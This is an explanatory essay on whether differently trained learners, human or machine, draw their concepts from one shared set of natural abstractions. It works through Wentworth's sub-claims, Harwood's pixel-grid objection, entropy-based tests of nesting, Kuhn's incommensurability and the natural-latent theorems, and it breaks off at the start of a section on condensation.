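# Do differently trained systems learn parts of one shared set of abstractions?

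## What does the claim of a shared set of abstractions say?

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. Temperature is an abstraction of a gas, and "tree" is an abstraction of many different arrangements of cells. People, animals and trained neural networks all depend on abstractions, and nobody knows in general how closely their abstractions agree. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed over several years, is the conjecture that they largely agree, because the physical world makes a few summaries much more useful than the rest.

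In a weaker version, the shared-set claim, two learners may end up with different concepts, but both draw them from one limited set that the environment fixes. One learner may have a part of the set that the other lacks, or a coarser version of what the other has. For example, "dog" is a coarsening of a list of dog breeds, and the list is a refinement of "dog", because knowing an animal's breed always settles whether it is a dog. The opposing view is that learners' concepts can cut across each other, and that no one limited set contains them both.

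### Why learners abstract, and why they might agree

Any learner is far smaller than the world it has to predict, so it cannot keep track of everything. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) estimates that an exact description of one apple, atom by atom, would take about 10^25 numbers. For many purposes a few numbers are enough, such as those for the apple's position and momentum. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) use the example of a computer chip in *Natural Abstractions*, an analysis of Wentworth's work. One can ignore the individual electrons and track only the voltages at certain points. One can then ignore the exact voltages too, treat the chip as an ideal logic circuit, and in most cases still predict what the program will do. They write an abstraction as a function F that takes a low-level system X and returns a summary F(X).

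Most such functions are useless, since discarding information at random loses crucial details and keeps irrelevant ones. The reason to expect different learners to settle on similar functions is that most details of a thing never affect anything far away from it. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out those effects before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and they would matter just as much to an animal with different aims.

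A gas in a box is the clearest example. Every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time the observer can predict only what follows from the total energy, the number of particles and the volume. Wentworth and David Lorell (2025), in *The Plan*, stress that this holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the chaos is a property of the gas. It is much less clear whether a similar argument applies to trees and chairs. *An Ontology of Representations*, a critical essay from 2026, disputes the argument even for the gas, because getting from molecules to those three quantities takes substantive choices and assumptions.

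Wentworth's original project statement, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), made three claims. The first, abstractability, is that the information about a system that matters far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn "approximately-the-same summaries". Wentworth's interest was practical. People care about trees, cars and other people rather than directly about quantum states, so anyone who wants a machine to respect human values needs a way to translate between human concepts and the machine's.

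"Approximately the same" is a strong claim, and it was qualified within the year. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), an overview by a participant in a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a distinction that John Maxwell had proposed. Under the unique abstraction hypothesis, there is one definitive abstraction, on which humans and AIs should both converge. Under the useful abstraction hypothesis, the space of good abstractions is small enough that an AI that searches widely has a fair chance of finding some that match ours.

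The overview applies the distinction to navigation. Polynesian sailors worked with concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow, which counts against a unique abstraction. But navigators everywhere might still have chosen their concepts from one discrete set. The environment would determine what was in the set, and navigators would choose from it according to their tools, aims and beliefs. This is the shared-set claim in outline. It is also compatible with a kind of uniqueness, because there could be one complete summary of everything that survives noise, with each learner picking up only parts of it.

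### The four sub-claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner made the weaker version precise by splitting the question of whether learners converge into four sub-claims. They set aside Wentworth's mathematical proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. They worded the sub-claims themselves to describe Wentworth's views, and checked their reading with him. They themselves thought it less clear how much overlap to expect.

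Sub-claim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For a rotating gear, one system may track its angular position and velocity, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none tracks the exact thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. Together, these systems track a fairly small body of information about the gear and leave nearly everything else unrepresented. It is unsettled which systems "most" includes. Wentworth's working answer was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which seems to describe both evolved brains and trained networks.

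This leaves a gap, because two learners can draw on the same quantities without either learner's value determining the other's. Let ω be the gear's rotational velocity and T its temperature, and suppose that a system tracks only a blend of them, aω + bT, for some fixed numbers a and b. Varying a and b smoothly gives infinitely many abstractions, each of which keeps slightly different information. Suppose one learner tracks ω + T and another tracks ω + 2T. If the first learner's value is 30, the second's could be 50 (with ω = 10 and T = 20) or 40 (with ω = 20 and T = 10). The second learner's value doesn't determine the first's either.

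Sub-claim 1b is that the abstractions most systems actually use form a roughly discrete set. The set includes rotational velocity and temperature but not arbitrary blends of the two. It is only roughly discrete because learners with different values or environments may do best with slightly different versions of an abstraction. Chan and colleagues take the claim to mean that this ambiguity is small enough that neighbouring abstractions don't overlap.

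Redundancy alone does not establish 1b. Any small patch of the gear is enough to determine both its velocity and its temperature, and therefore every blend of the two. Chan and colleagues point out that these blends are thus also functions of redundant information. Wentworth and Lorell reported in 2025 that their later formalism, natural latents, can in some cases single out one way of dividing a summary into components, but they still listed which representations are natural as an open problem. The theory is therefore incomplete for 1b, the sub-claim that does the most to rule out rival concepts.

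Even if 1a and 1b both hold, two learners might have almost no abstractions in common. If the environment supplied 10,000 natural abstractions and each learner held 100 of them at random, they would share one on average. Both would be drawing on the same set, but neither would understand much of what the other was tracking. An advanced AI could likewise have concepts that are natural but foreign to people.

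According to sub-claim 1c, which is meant to exclude that outcome, most general-purpose cognitive systems, including humans, can in principle learn all the natural abstractions, whichever ones they currently have. For example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn the concept from very few examples. The concepts a learner lacks then depend on what it has encountered so far, and two learners with few abstractions in common could come to understand each other by looking at the same things. Chan and colleagues add the caveat that a much larger system may track things in more detail than a human brain can handle.

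Sub-claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use natural abstractions. Even if this is true, there may be many natural abstractions that no human currently uses. Chan and colleagues cite some evidence for the sub-claim, such as image generators that internally represent trees and AlphaZero, a game-playing program that represents human chess concepts. They say the wider evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks learn the same things.

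### Harwood's objection and Wentworth's reply

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argued that the hypothesis is either false or close to trivial. Harwood gave several counterexamples, including a game on a grid of pixels in which players with different goals divide the grid differently. From these, Harwood concluded that learners could be expected to converge provided that they had similar senses, environments, physical constraints, selection pressures and goals. Learners that meet all these conditions are hardly "a wide variety of cognitive systems", and the claim comes close to what Harwood named the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, which says that systems converge if they are exactly alike in every respect. Harwood also issued a challenge to name any abstraction, claiming that a change to one of the conditions would produce a system without it.

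Wentworth answered in the comments that the environment does have to be mostly the same. The learners' senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the learners must be before they converge. Humans cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful human abstractions as human capabilities grew. Goals and selection pressures can also differ, but they must reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and the system has to acquire those capabilities. One of the standard ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that learners with different goals do not converge.

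Wentworth added that a narrower or weaker agent will typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, and that similar senses or goals will push such agents towards similar subsets. The hypothesis is falsifiable even for weak agents, because it treats natural abstractions as discrete and so predicts that these agents' abstractions should not be spread over a continuum.

Harwood then asked whether an agent with a very unnatural goal, such as having particular atoms in particular positions, would also be forced to use natural abstractions. Wentworth answered that it could do without them, but simulating the world at the quantum level would take exponentially more computation, or the agent might need enormous amounts of data. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, but then it would predict badly. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct uses the natural abstractions,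 so nearly all highly capable systems should end up using them.

This seems a good answer to Harwood's challenge as far as the shared-set claim goes, since a system that lacks some abstraction just has a smaller subset. But if any missing concept can count as a smaller subset, learners that fail to converge are no longer evidence against the claim. Harwood complained about this pattern in the discussion, saying that people would readily agree that many systems do not share abstractions and then carry on as before.

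Two predictions can still be tested. Blends like ω + 2T should be rare in real learners, and gaps between learners should close as they become more capable. Testing the second prediction requires an independent measure of generality, such as the range of tasks a system can do. Wentworth holds that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions, so without such a measure, sub-claim 1c becomes true by definition.

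### Does agreement come from the world or from the learners?

Full convergence still has defenders, and the best-known statement of the view comes from machine learning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that images, text and other data are all projections of one underlying reality. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that the input produces. Huh and colleagues argue that as models train on more data and more tasks, their representations have to capture more about that reality, and so align towards a single end point as scale increases. They also note that models with different sensors may not reach identical representations, since touch can convey an object's shape but never its colour. This limit brings their view closer to the shared-set claim, because a learner that knows only shapes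 has part of what a learner with sight can have.

Full convergence implies that differences between learners shrink with scale. Under the shared-set claim, differences can persist for as long as the learners' senses and tasks differ, but they should consist of abstractions that some learners lack or that some learners divide more finely than others.

Kulveit doubts an assumption that both positions share, namely that agreement between learners reveals structure in the world. Kulveit draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors but look remarkably alike because they all needed to swim fast and efficiently. Similarly, learners that face similar data and pressures will arrive at similar abstractions. But the shark's shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once, and squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas with completely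 different bodies. Agreement between learners might likewise be real and robust in every case anyone has tried, yet disappear when the architecture or the training changes. Kulveit gives the example of image classifiers, which agree with people on ordinary photographs but can disagree with them after tiny, deliberately chosen alterations.

On this account, convergence comes in degrees. Kulveit expects aliens in our universe to have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. They would probably also have something like containers, tools and markets if they lived at a similar scale to us in similar surroundings, and apples, money and promises if they studied Earth or trained on human data. This view is a weaker claim than natural abstractions, so most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits it too. But finding that similar systems converge cannot show whether their abstractions are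 features of the world or of learners under similar pressure.

*An Ontology of Representations* adds a reason to take that worry seriously for present-day AI. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed and aimed at things they found interesting, so a model trained on all of them would still learn the world as humans measure it.

The first commenter on Kulveit's post replied that the contrast is less sharp than it looks. In this commenter's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, and nearly every learner is under both. If agents had to share more than these pressures to converge, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the biological analogy, arguing that wings evolved repeatedly because physical law limits the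 ways to fly, so the convergence and the structure of the world are two aspects of one phenomenon.

Kulveit, who has described some of the strongest pressures on abstractions as highly universal, would accept much of this. But universal pressures determine the outcome only if few solutions satisfy them, and the animal examples are mixed evidence on whether that is so. Sharks and squid, for instance, are subject to the same laws of hydrodynamics but swim in different ways.

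## When do two sets of concepts count as rivals?

A concept sorts situations into categories, so one can compare two learners by how they sort the same situations. If every situation falls into exactly one category, mathematicians call the sorting a partition. *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* (Yu, Mineyev and Varshney, 2018) defines an abstraction as a partition, because putting things in one category means ignoring how they differ. A partition doesn't depend on what the categories are called, so a classifier that labels every man a woman and every woman a man divides people in the same way as a classifier that is always right.

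### Nested and cross-cutting partitions

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) defines partition A as a refinement of partition B, and B as a coarsening of A, if any two situations that share a category in A also share one in B. Some pairs of partitions are cross-cutting, meaning that neither can be produced by merging categories of the other. Yu and colleagues give the example of bats, dogs and eagles. Sorting them into mammals and birds puts the bats with the dogs, while sorting them into fliers and non-fliers puts the bats with the eagles.

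A learner usually has many concepts. Together they form one overall partition, in which two situations share a category only if none of the concepts distinguishes them. If one learner's concepts are a subset of another's, its overall partition is a coarsening of the other's. The reverse need not be true. For example, if one learner tracks only a blend of a gear's velocity and temperature and another tracks both quantities separately, the first learner's partition is a coarsening of the second's, but the second learner may not have the blend as a concept.

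Conditional entropy can show which of these definitions two partitions meet. H(A|B) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a situation's category in A once its category in B is known. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If H(A|B) and H(B|A) are both zero, the partitions are equivalent. If only H(A|B) is zero, a situation's category in B always determines its category in A, so A is a coarsening of B. If neither is zero, the partitions are cross-cutting. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the condition H(A|B) = 0 to order pieces of information.

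Two partitions can cross-cut in this sense without being rivals. Suppose that poodles, beagles, Siamese cats and Persian cats turn up equally often. A dog breeder distinguishes poodles from beagles but groups all the cats together, and a cat breeder does the reverse. When the cat breeder's category is "dog", which happens half the time, one bit of uncertainty remains about the dog breeder's category. When it is one of the cat breeds, none remains. The average is 0.5 bits, and by symmetry it is the same in the other direction. Neither partition determines the other, but nobody would call the breeders' concepts rivals, because both sets come from one family tree and each divides a different branch more finely.

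### What the learners have in common

Any two partitions have a common refinement, which keeps every distinction that either learner makes. They also have a common coarsening, the finest partition that each learner can work out from its own partition. For the two breeders, the common refinement is the list of four breeds and the common coarsening is the division into dogs and cats.

*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) illustrates the common coarsening with two camera systems at a road junction, whose manufacturers use different labels. One system labels a passing vehicle "car", and the other labels it "sedan". Only the second can tell a sedan from an SUV, but each can work out from its own label that the object is a light vehicle. The finest labels on which the two can always agree are "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person".

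In 1973 the information theorists Péter Gács and János Körner proposed a measure of what two variables share in this strict sense. The measure, called common information, is the entropy of the common coarsening, which is one bit for the breeders. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) gives a simple way to find the common coarsening. The method lists the categories of both learners and draws a line between two of them whenever some situation falls into both. It then merges categories that the lines connect, directly or through others, into one.

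This procedure also makes the measure fragile, because a single exception can join two groups that were separate. Suppose two learners each sort animals into equal numbers of cats and dogs, and their verdicts differ at random on one animal in a hundred. Each learner's verdict leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other's, but the disagreements reduce their common information from one bit to zero. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) states that two variables can be "highly correlated and yet have nothing explicitly in common".

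Real learners are never free of exceptions, so neither conditional entropy will be exactly zero. Karakasis and Saad describe a relaxed version of the measure that allows a small amount of remaining uncertainty. Anyone comparing real learners has to choose how much to allow, and that choice partly determines how many pairs count as nested.

### The pixel game in numbers

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood imagines a game played on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and flips the pixels' colours. One player earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The other earns a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Both see the whole grid, and both have to use a program too short to have a separate instruction for each pixel. Harwood suspected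 that the first player would end up with concepts of the two halves and the second with concepts of the rim and the centre, but didn't train any systems to test this.

The situation here is the cursor's position, with all 36 squares equally likely. The top half contains 10 of the 20 rim squares and 8 of the 16 centre squares. The chance that the cursor is in the top half is therefore one half whether it is on the rim or in the centre, so the two partitions are statistically independent. Knowing whether the cursor is on the rim or in the centre leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the half, and knowing the half leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty about rim or centre. All four combinations occur, so the lines connect everything and the common coarsening is empty, with just one category that covers the whole board.

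A player who thought in quadrants of 9 squares would be a different case, because the quadrant always determines the half, while knowing the half still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the quadrant.

| A | B | Bits left about A, given B | Bits left about B, given A | Common information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Quadrants | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halves | Rim and centre | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Dog breeder | Cat breeder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

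The sum of the two conditional entropies is a standard distance between partitions, called the variation of information. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) shows that it equals the distance from A to the common refinement plus the distance from that refinement to B. Halves and quadrants are 1 bit apart, and so are the two breeders, but only the halves and quadrants are nested. Because a single similarity score between two learners cannot distinguish nesting from cross-cutting, both conditional entropies have to be measured separately.

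Independence is also a fairly harmless way to cross-cut. A square has a half and a position relative to the rim, just as a ball has a colour and a size, and one learner could easily track both. Blends are more troublesome. Suppose that a gear's velocity ω and temperature T vary independently along bell curves of equal width. If one learner tracks ω + T and another tracks ω + 2T, the two quantities have a correlation of 0.95. Each carries about 1.66 bits of information about the other, yet their common information is zero. Karakasis and Saad note that this is true of any normally distributed pair that is less than perfectly correlated. A lot of shared information with no common part therefore suggests blends but doesn't prove them, because two noisy measurements of one quantity produce the same pattern.

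### Is there always a shared set?

A defender of the shared-set claim can reply that both players in the pixel game draw on one set. The common refinement of their concepts has four categories, of 10, 8, 10 and 8 squares, and each player's concepts can be formed by merging some of these categories.

But this answer works for every possible example, because any two partitions have a common refinement. The partition that gives each of the 36 squares its own category refines every other partition of the board. So unless the shared set is limited in size, the claim that two learners draw on it is consistent with any categories they might learn.

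Adding players shows what a limit would mean. Two players' concepts combine into four categories, and it takes 1.99 bits to say which one the cursor is in. A third player, who cares about the left and right halves, brings the total to 8 categories and 2.99 bits. A fourth, who wants a chequerboard, brings it to 16 categories and about 3.97 bits. Giving the exact square takes only 5.17 bits. If every new goal adds nearly a whole bit, the players aren't drawing on a limited set in any interesting sense. The claim has content only if the total levels off as learners are added, far below the number of bits needed for a complete description.

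The shared set must also exclude some coarsenings. Even the four categories from the first two players have 15 coarsenings, counting the one that leaves them all separate and the one that merges them all. One of the 15 puts the top part of the rim together with the bottom part of the centre, and the rest of the board in a second category. It cuts across both players' concepts and seems a poor candidate for a natural abstraction. Units raise a similar problem. One reader of Harwood's post suggested that distance is a natural abstraction and the metre is not, since other cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia. Whole metres and whole yards cut across each other, but both are coarsenings of distance. If being a coarsening of distance is enough to belong to the shared set, then every other way of dividing a length belongs too.

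Wentworth replied to Harwood that the interesting predictions come from discreteness. Taken literally, this is too weak, because even the full set of about 34 billion ways to divide 36 squares into two groups is discrete. The predictions require sparseness, meaning few members with wide gaps between them. For example, moving one square from the top half to the bottom half gives a partition only 0.31 bits away from the original, and there are 36 near-copies of this kind. The rim-and-centre partition is 1.99 bits away. A sparse set could contain both the halves and the rim, but learners' concepts should not be scattered over the near-copies, and blends and arbitrary mergers should be rare. Chan and colleagues allow for slight differences between learners, but nobody seems to have specified how many bits count as slight.

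How people learn words is some evidence for sparseness. If all 34 billion two-way divisions were candidates for the meaning of a new word, a listener would have to hear about nearly every square before being sure. With eight candidates, three well-chosen examples could be enough. People do pick up words from a few examples, so they must be choosing among few candidates. But the candidates could be few because human brains share a bias rather than because of the environment.

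Entropy alone can't produce the short list. There are about 4.5 billion ways to split the board into two groups of 18, and each carries exactly one bit, including the split into top and bottom halves. In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter proposed studying all the partitions of a space together with its probability distribution, to avoid assuming in advance which things are similar. If all the squares on the board are equally likely, this approach gives no reason to prefer the top half to 18 squares picked at random. The preference has to come from further facts about the environment, such as which information reaches many distant places.

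The reader who contrasted distance with the metre also argued that which abstractions are natural depends on what counts as the environment. If the environment is only the board, the halves, the rim and the centre are all unnatural, because they exist only in the players' goals. Once both players share the board, all of these concepts become natural, because each player needs the other's concepts to predict what the other will do.

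This reader has a fair point, because other agents are part of a learner's environment. But a defender of the shared-set claim could abuse it by adding a player with any goal, finding that it divides the board in some odd way, and adding that division to the set afterwards. Researchers can prevent this by specifying the environment, including any other agents, and writing down the set before they look at what the learner has learned. They can then test the reader's prediction that the player who cares about halves will come to track the rim after enough games on a shared board.

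Two learners' concepts are rivals if they cut across each other and no sparse set of concepts, fixed in advance, accounts for both. By this standard, Harwood's original game is a counterexample to the idea of one shared set, since nothing about the board favours either player's concepts. It is a weak counterexample, because the pixels do nothing until somebody flips them, so there is almost no structure for a learner to find.

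### Kinds that overlap

Philosophers of science met the same problem in the history of astronomy and chemistry. Thomas Kuhn argued that theories separated by a scientific revolution have no common measure, and he later traced the difficulty to kind terms such as "planet". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that two kinds in one theory may not overlap unless one includes the other. No dog is also a cat, for example. Across a revolution, some kinds in the old theory partly overlap kinds in the new one, which breaks this no-overlap principle.

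Ptolemy's astronomy counts the Sun, the Moon, Mars and Jupiter as planets, but not Earth. In the Copernican system, Earth, Mars and Jupiter are planets, the Sun is a star and the Moon is a satellite. If we weight these five bodies equally, knowing a body's Copernican category leaves 0.55 bits of uncertainty about its Ptolemaic one, and knowing its Ptolemaic category leaves 1.2 bits about its Copernican one. The two classifications have zero common information.

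A common refinement exists here too, with Mars and Jupiter in one category and each of the other three bodies in its own. Kuhn thought that this approach misses the difficulty, because kind terms come with laws about their members. "Planets orbit the Sun" is incoherent in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the Sun is itself a planet. Kuhn advised learning both vocabularies and keeping them apart, without trying to translate. Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, objects that Kuhn's account rests on an ill-defined notion of untranslatability. The partition test avoids that problem, but it compares only which things learners group together, not what they expect of each group.

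McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points out that Kuhn conflated two rules, one against overlapping kinds within a single science and one against overlap between the kinds of competing sciences. The first rule is plainly false. In the periodic table, nitrogen, arsenic and bismuth share a column, but nitrogen is a nonmetal, arsenic a semimetal and bismuth a metal. Biologists likewise use the overlapping kinds "mammal", "carnivore" and "female" together. McDonough keeps only the rule for competing sciences, where each side holds that its own kinds are the best available description of the subject.

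Muhammad Ali Khalidi reached a similar view of overlap in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, which gives counterexamples to the claim that genuine natural kinds never cut across each other. Khalidi's *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* uses atoms as an example. Carbon-14 belongs with carbon-12 when atoms are sorted by atomic number, and with nitrogen-14 when they are sorted by mass. Franklin-Hall (2015) counts Khalidi and John Dupré among the pluralists, who hold that many ways of grouping things are equally valid and suit different projects. Franklin-Hall adds that even on this view, not every grouping is supposed to count as a natural kind.

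Pluralism protects the shared-set claim from one objection but raises another. If physicists can sort atoms by atomic number and by mass, then a shared set can include concepts that cut across each other. Finding two learners with cross-cutting concepts therefore doesn't refute the claim. But if each new project can require a new scheme, the set may keep growing, as it did with the players on the board. Whether it does is an empirical question that the philosophical examples don't settle.

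Donald Davidson doubted that there could be radically different concepts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he tied having a different conceptual scheme to speaking a language one cannot translate, and argued that nobody could judge other people's concepts to be radically different from their own. This is a good argument against the idea that translation could fail completely. The two pixel players share no category, but they share the board, so one could teach the other what "rim" means by pointing out its 20 squares.

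Partial failure is harder to dismiss. *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) reports that Davidson rejected it too, partly because an interpreter cannot cleanly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Someone who hears a Ptolemaic astronomer call the Sun a planet could conclude either that the astronomer has a different concept of planet or that the astronomer has the ordinary concept and a false belief about the Sun. The difference remains on either reading, and the two conditional entropies are the same, because they depend only on how each side sorts the five bodies.

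## What do the theorems on shared latent variables prove?

Conditional entropy can show whether two learners' concepts nest, but it gives no reason to expect them to. Two mathematical theories are attempts to supply one. Both concern latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a learner posits to explain its observations. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents gives conditions under which one learner's latent must be a coarsening of another's. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation compares whole systems of latents.

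### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have modelled the same data, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of the two parts, but each explains the data with a different latent. Because their predictions are identical, no further data of this kind could show that one of them has the wrong latent. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

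The theorems rely on two properties of latent variables. A latent mediates between two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if the parts are independent given its value. A latent is redundant if either part alone is enough to determine its value. A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant chunks of the gas have the same temperature, so either chunk is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry no information about those in the other.

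*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) uses a toy data set that is easier to calculate with. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word of a short text is then a random choice between the topic's two words, which are "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. Let X₁ be the first word and X₂ the second. The topic is redundant, because either word is enough to identify it. It also mediates, because someone who knows the topic learns nothing about the second word from the first. So the topic is a natural latent.

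Suppose Alice uses the topic as her latent and Bob uses the first word, X₁. Bob's choice is clumsy, but it does mediate, because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once its value is known. Alice's latent is a coarsening of Bob's, because the first word always determines the topic ("cat" implies animals), while the topic leaves one bit of uncertainty about the first word.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, in general, any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a short commentary with an alternative proof, explains that this is because a mediator contains essentially all the information that the two parts share, while a redundant latent contains only shared information.

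To prove the exact case, let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant latent. We can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, which gives two copies of it. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two copies are too. But the copies are always equal, and a variable can be independent of its own copy only if it is constant. Λ′ is therefore constant given Λ, so Λ determines Λ′ and H(Λ′|Λ) = 0.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

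H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the information that the two parts still share given Λ. The other two terms are the redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell use a single number for both, so their bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

If Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from any latent Bob uses to mediate the same data. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to be recoverable in this way. Bob could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as his latent, so a latent that Alice can recover whatever Bob chooses must be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

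The guarantee holds in only one direction. A third agent could use the second word as a latent. Bob's latent and the third agent's would both determine the topic, but each would leave one bit of uncertainty about the other. All three agents would share the topic, and the theorem doesn't limit how much Bob's and the third agent's latents could otherwise differ. Two agents are guaranteed to have equivalent latents only if both latents are natural.

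The theorem also doesn't rule out latents that blend different quantities. Suppose two patches of the rotating gear have only its velocity ω and temperature T in common. The pair (ω, T) is a natural latent, but the pair (ω + T, ω + 2T) carries the same information, so it is equally natural. ω + T alone doesn't mediate between the patches, because they still share information that it omits, so a learner that tracks only ω + T can't be Bob in the theorem. Even so, anyone with a full model of the gear could calculate ω + T. The theorem therefore supports the idea that learners' information nests, but not sub-claim 1b, that they divide this information into the same discrete pieces.

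### The biased coin

Wentworth and Lorell work out the approximate version for a coin of unknown bias, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are X₁ and X₂.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches, since the flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. The first batch's majority side is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Wentworth and Lorell's formula gives 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the bias should leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Counting the two redundancy errors separately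 (0 and 0.058 bits) halves the bound to about 0.06 bits, and the bias actually leaves about 0.04 bits.

The majority, on the other hand, shows only whether the bias is above or below one half, so it is very nearly a coarsening of the bias. A learner who knows the exact bias can understand one who thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", but the second learner cannot work out the exact bias.

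The majority side isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between batches. Among coins that land mostly heads, a batch with 900 heads still predicts about 900 in another batch. The bias is a better candidate, but a single batch doesn't quite determine it. However long the batches are, a second one of the same length narrows the estimate by a factor of about 1.4, or half a bit. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, so an error of half a bit is tolerable but not negligible.

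Some data have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Two noisy measurements of one quantity don't meet this condition. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the interesting cases to be approximate.

The theorem has other conditions that real learners may not meet. Alice and Bob have to agree on how to split the data into parts, and Bob's latent has to account for everything the parts share. Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions, and the guarantee can fail if their data differ.

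Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to think that learners will often find natural latents when they exist. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel benefits from using it. It is also the largest redundant latent, which suits a system that must not depend on any single input. This argument about why natural latents are useful to learners seems plausible, but the theorems don't prove that learners will find them.

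### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

The translation theorem uses a strict form of redundancy, in which each part of the data determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent deterministic. Many promising latents meet only a looser condition, and they call these stochastic. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they set out to connect the two conditions. A reader of the paper gave the example of a foggy mirror and goose pimples, which both depend on the temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, and vice versa, but neither observation reveals the exact temperature.

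Their August 2025 post claimed to prove that an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with an approximate deterministic one. In the example, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, provided that goose pimples appear at about the same temperature. Alfred Harwood, who invented the pixel game, and Jeremy Gillen then found an invalid step in the proof. Wentworth and Lorell added a note to the online version of *Natural Latents* saying that the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was still open. The translation theorem still holds because it doesn't depend on this proof, but the flaw made it uncertain how widely the theorem applies.

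*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, a post from January 2026, reported failed attempts at a repair, along with numerical evidence that the conjecture was true. It suggested that an automated theorem prover might "crack it in the next year or two". In August 2026 Lorell posted a proof that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error. Language models helped produce the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked it. Other people soon reduced the factor to 96, extended the result to any number of observations, and showed that the factor can't be lower than 1.948.

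So the gap has closed, but the size of the factor matters in practice. Given a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits, the first version of the proof guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 1.8 bits. The topic in Kirchner's example carries only one bit, so that bound is useless there. With the factor of 96, the bound is about 0.1 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result useful for latents with much larger errors.

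### Condensation

A natural latent is a single summary of what some parts of the data share, but learners have many concepts that apply to overlapping parts of the world. In Eisenstat's theory, each latent therefore has a scope, the set of observations it contributes to. In a three-word text, the topic's scope is all three words, while the scope of the choice between "cat" and "dog" is only one word.

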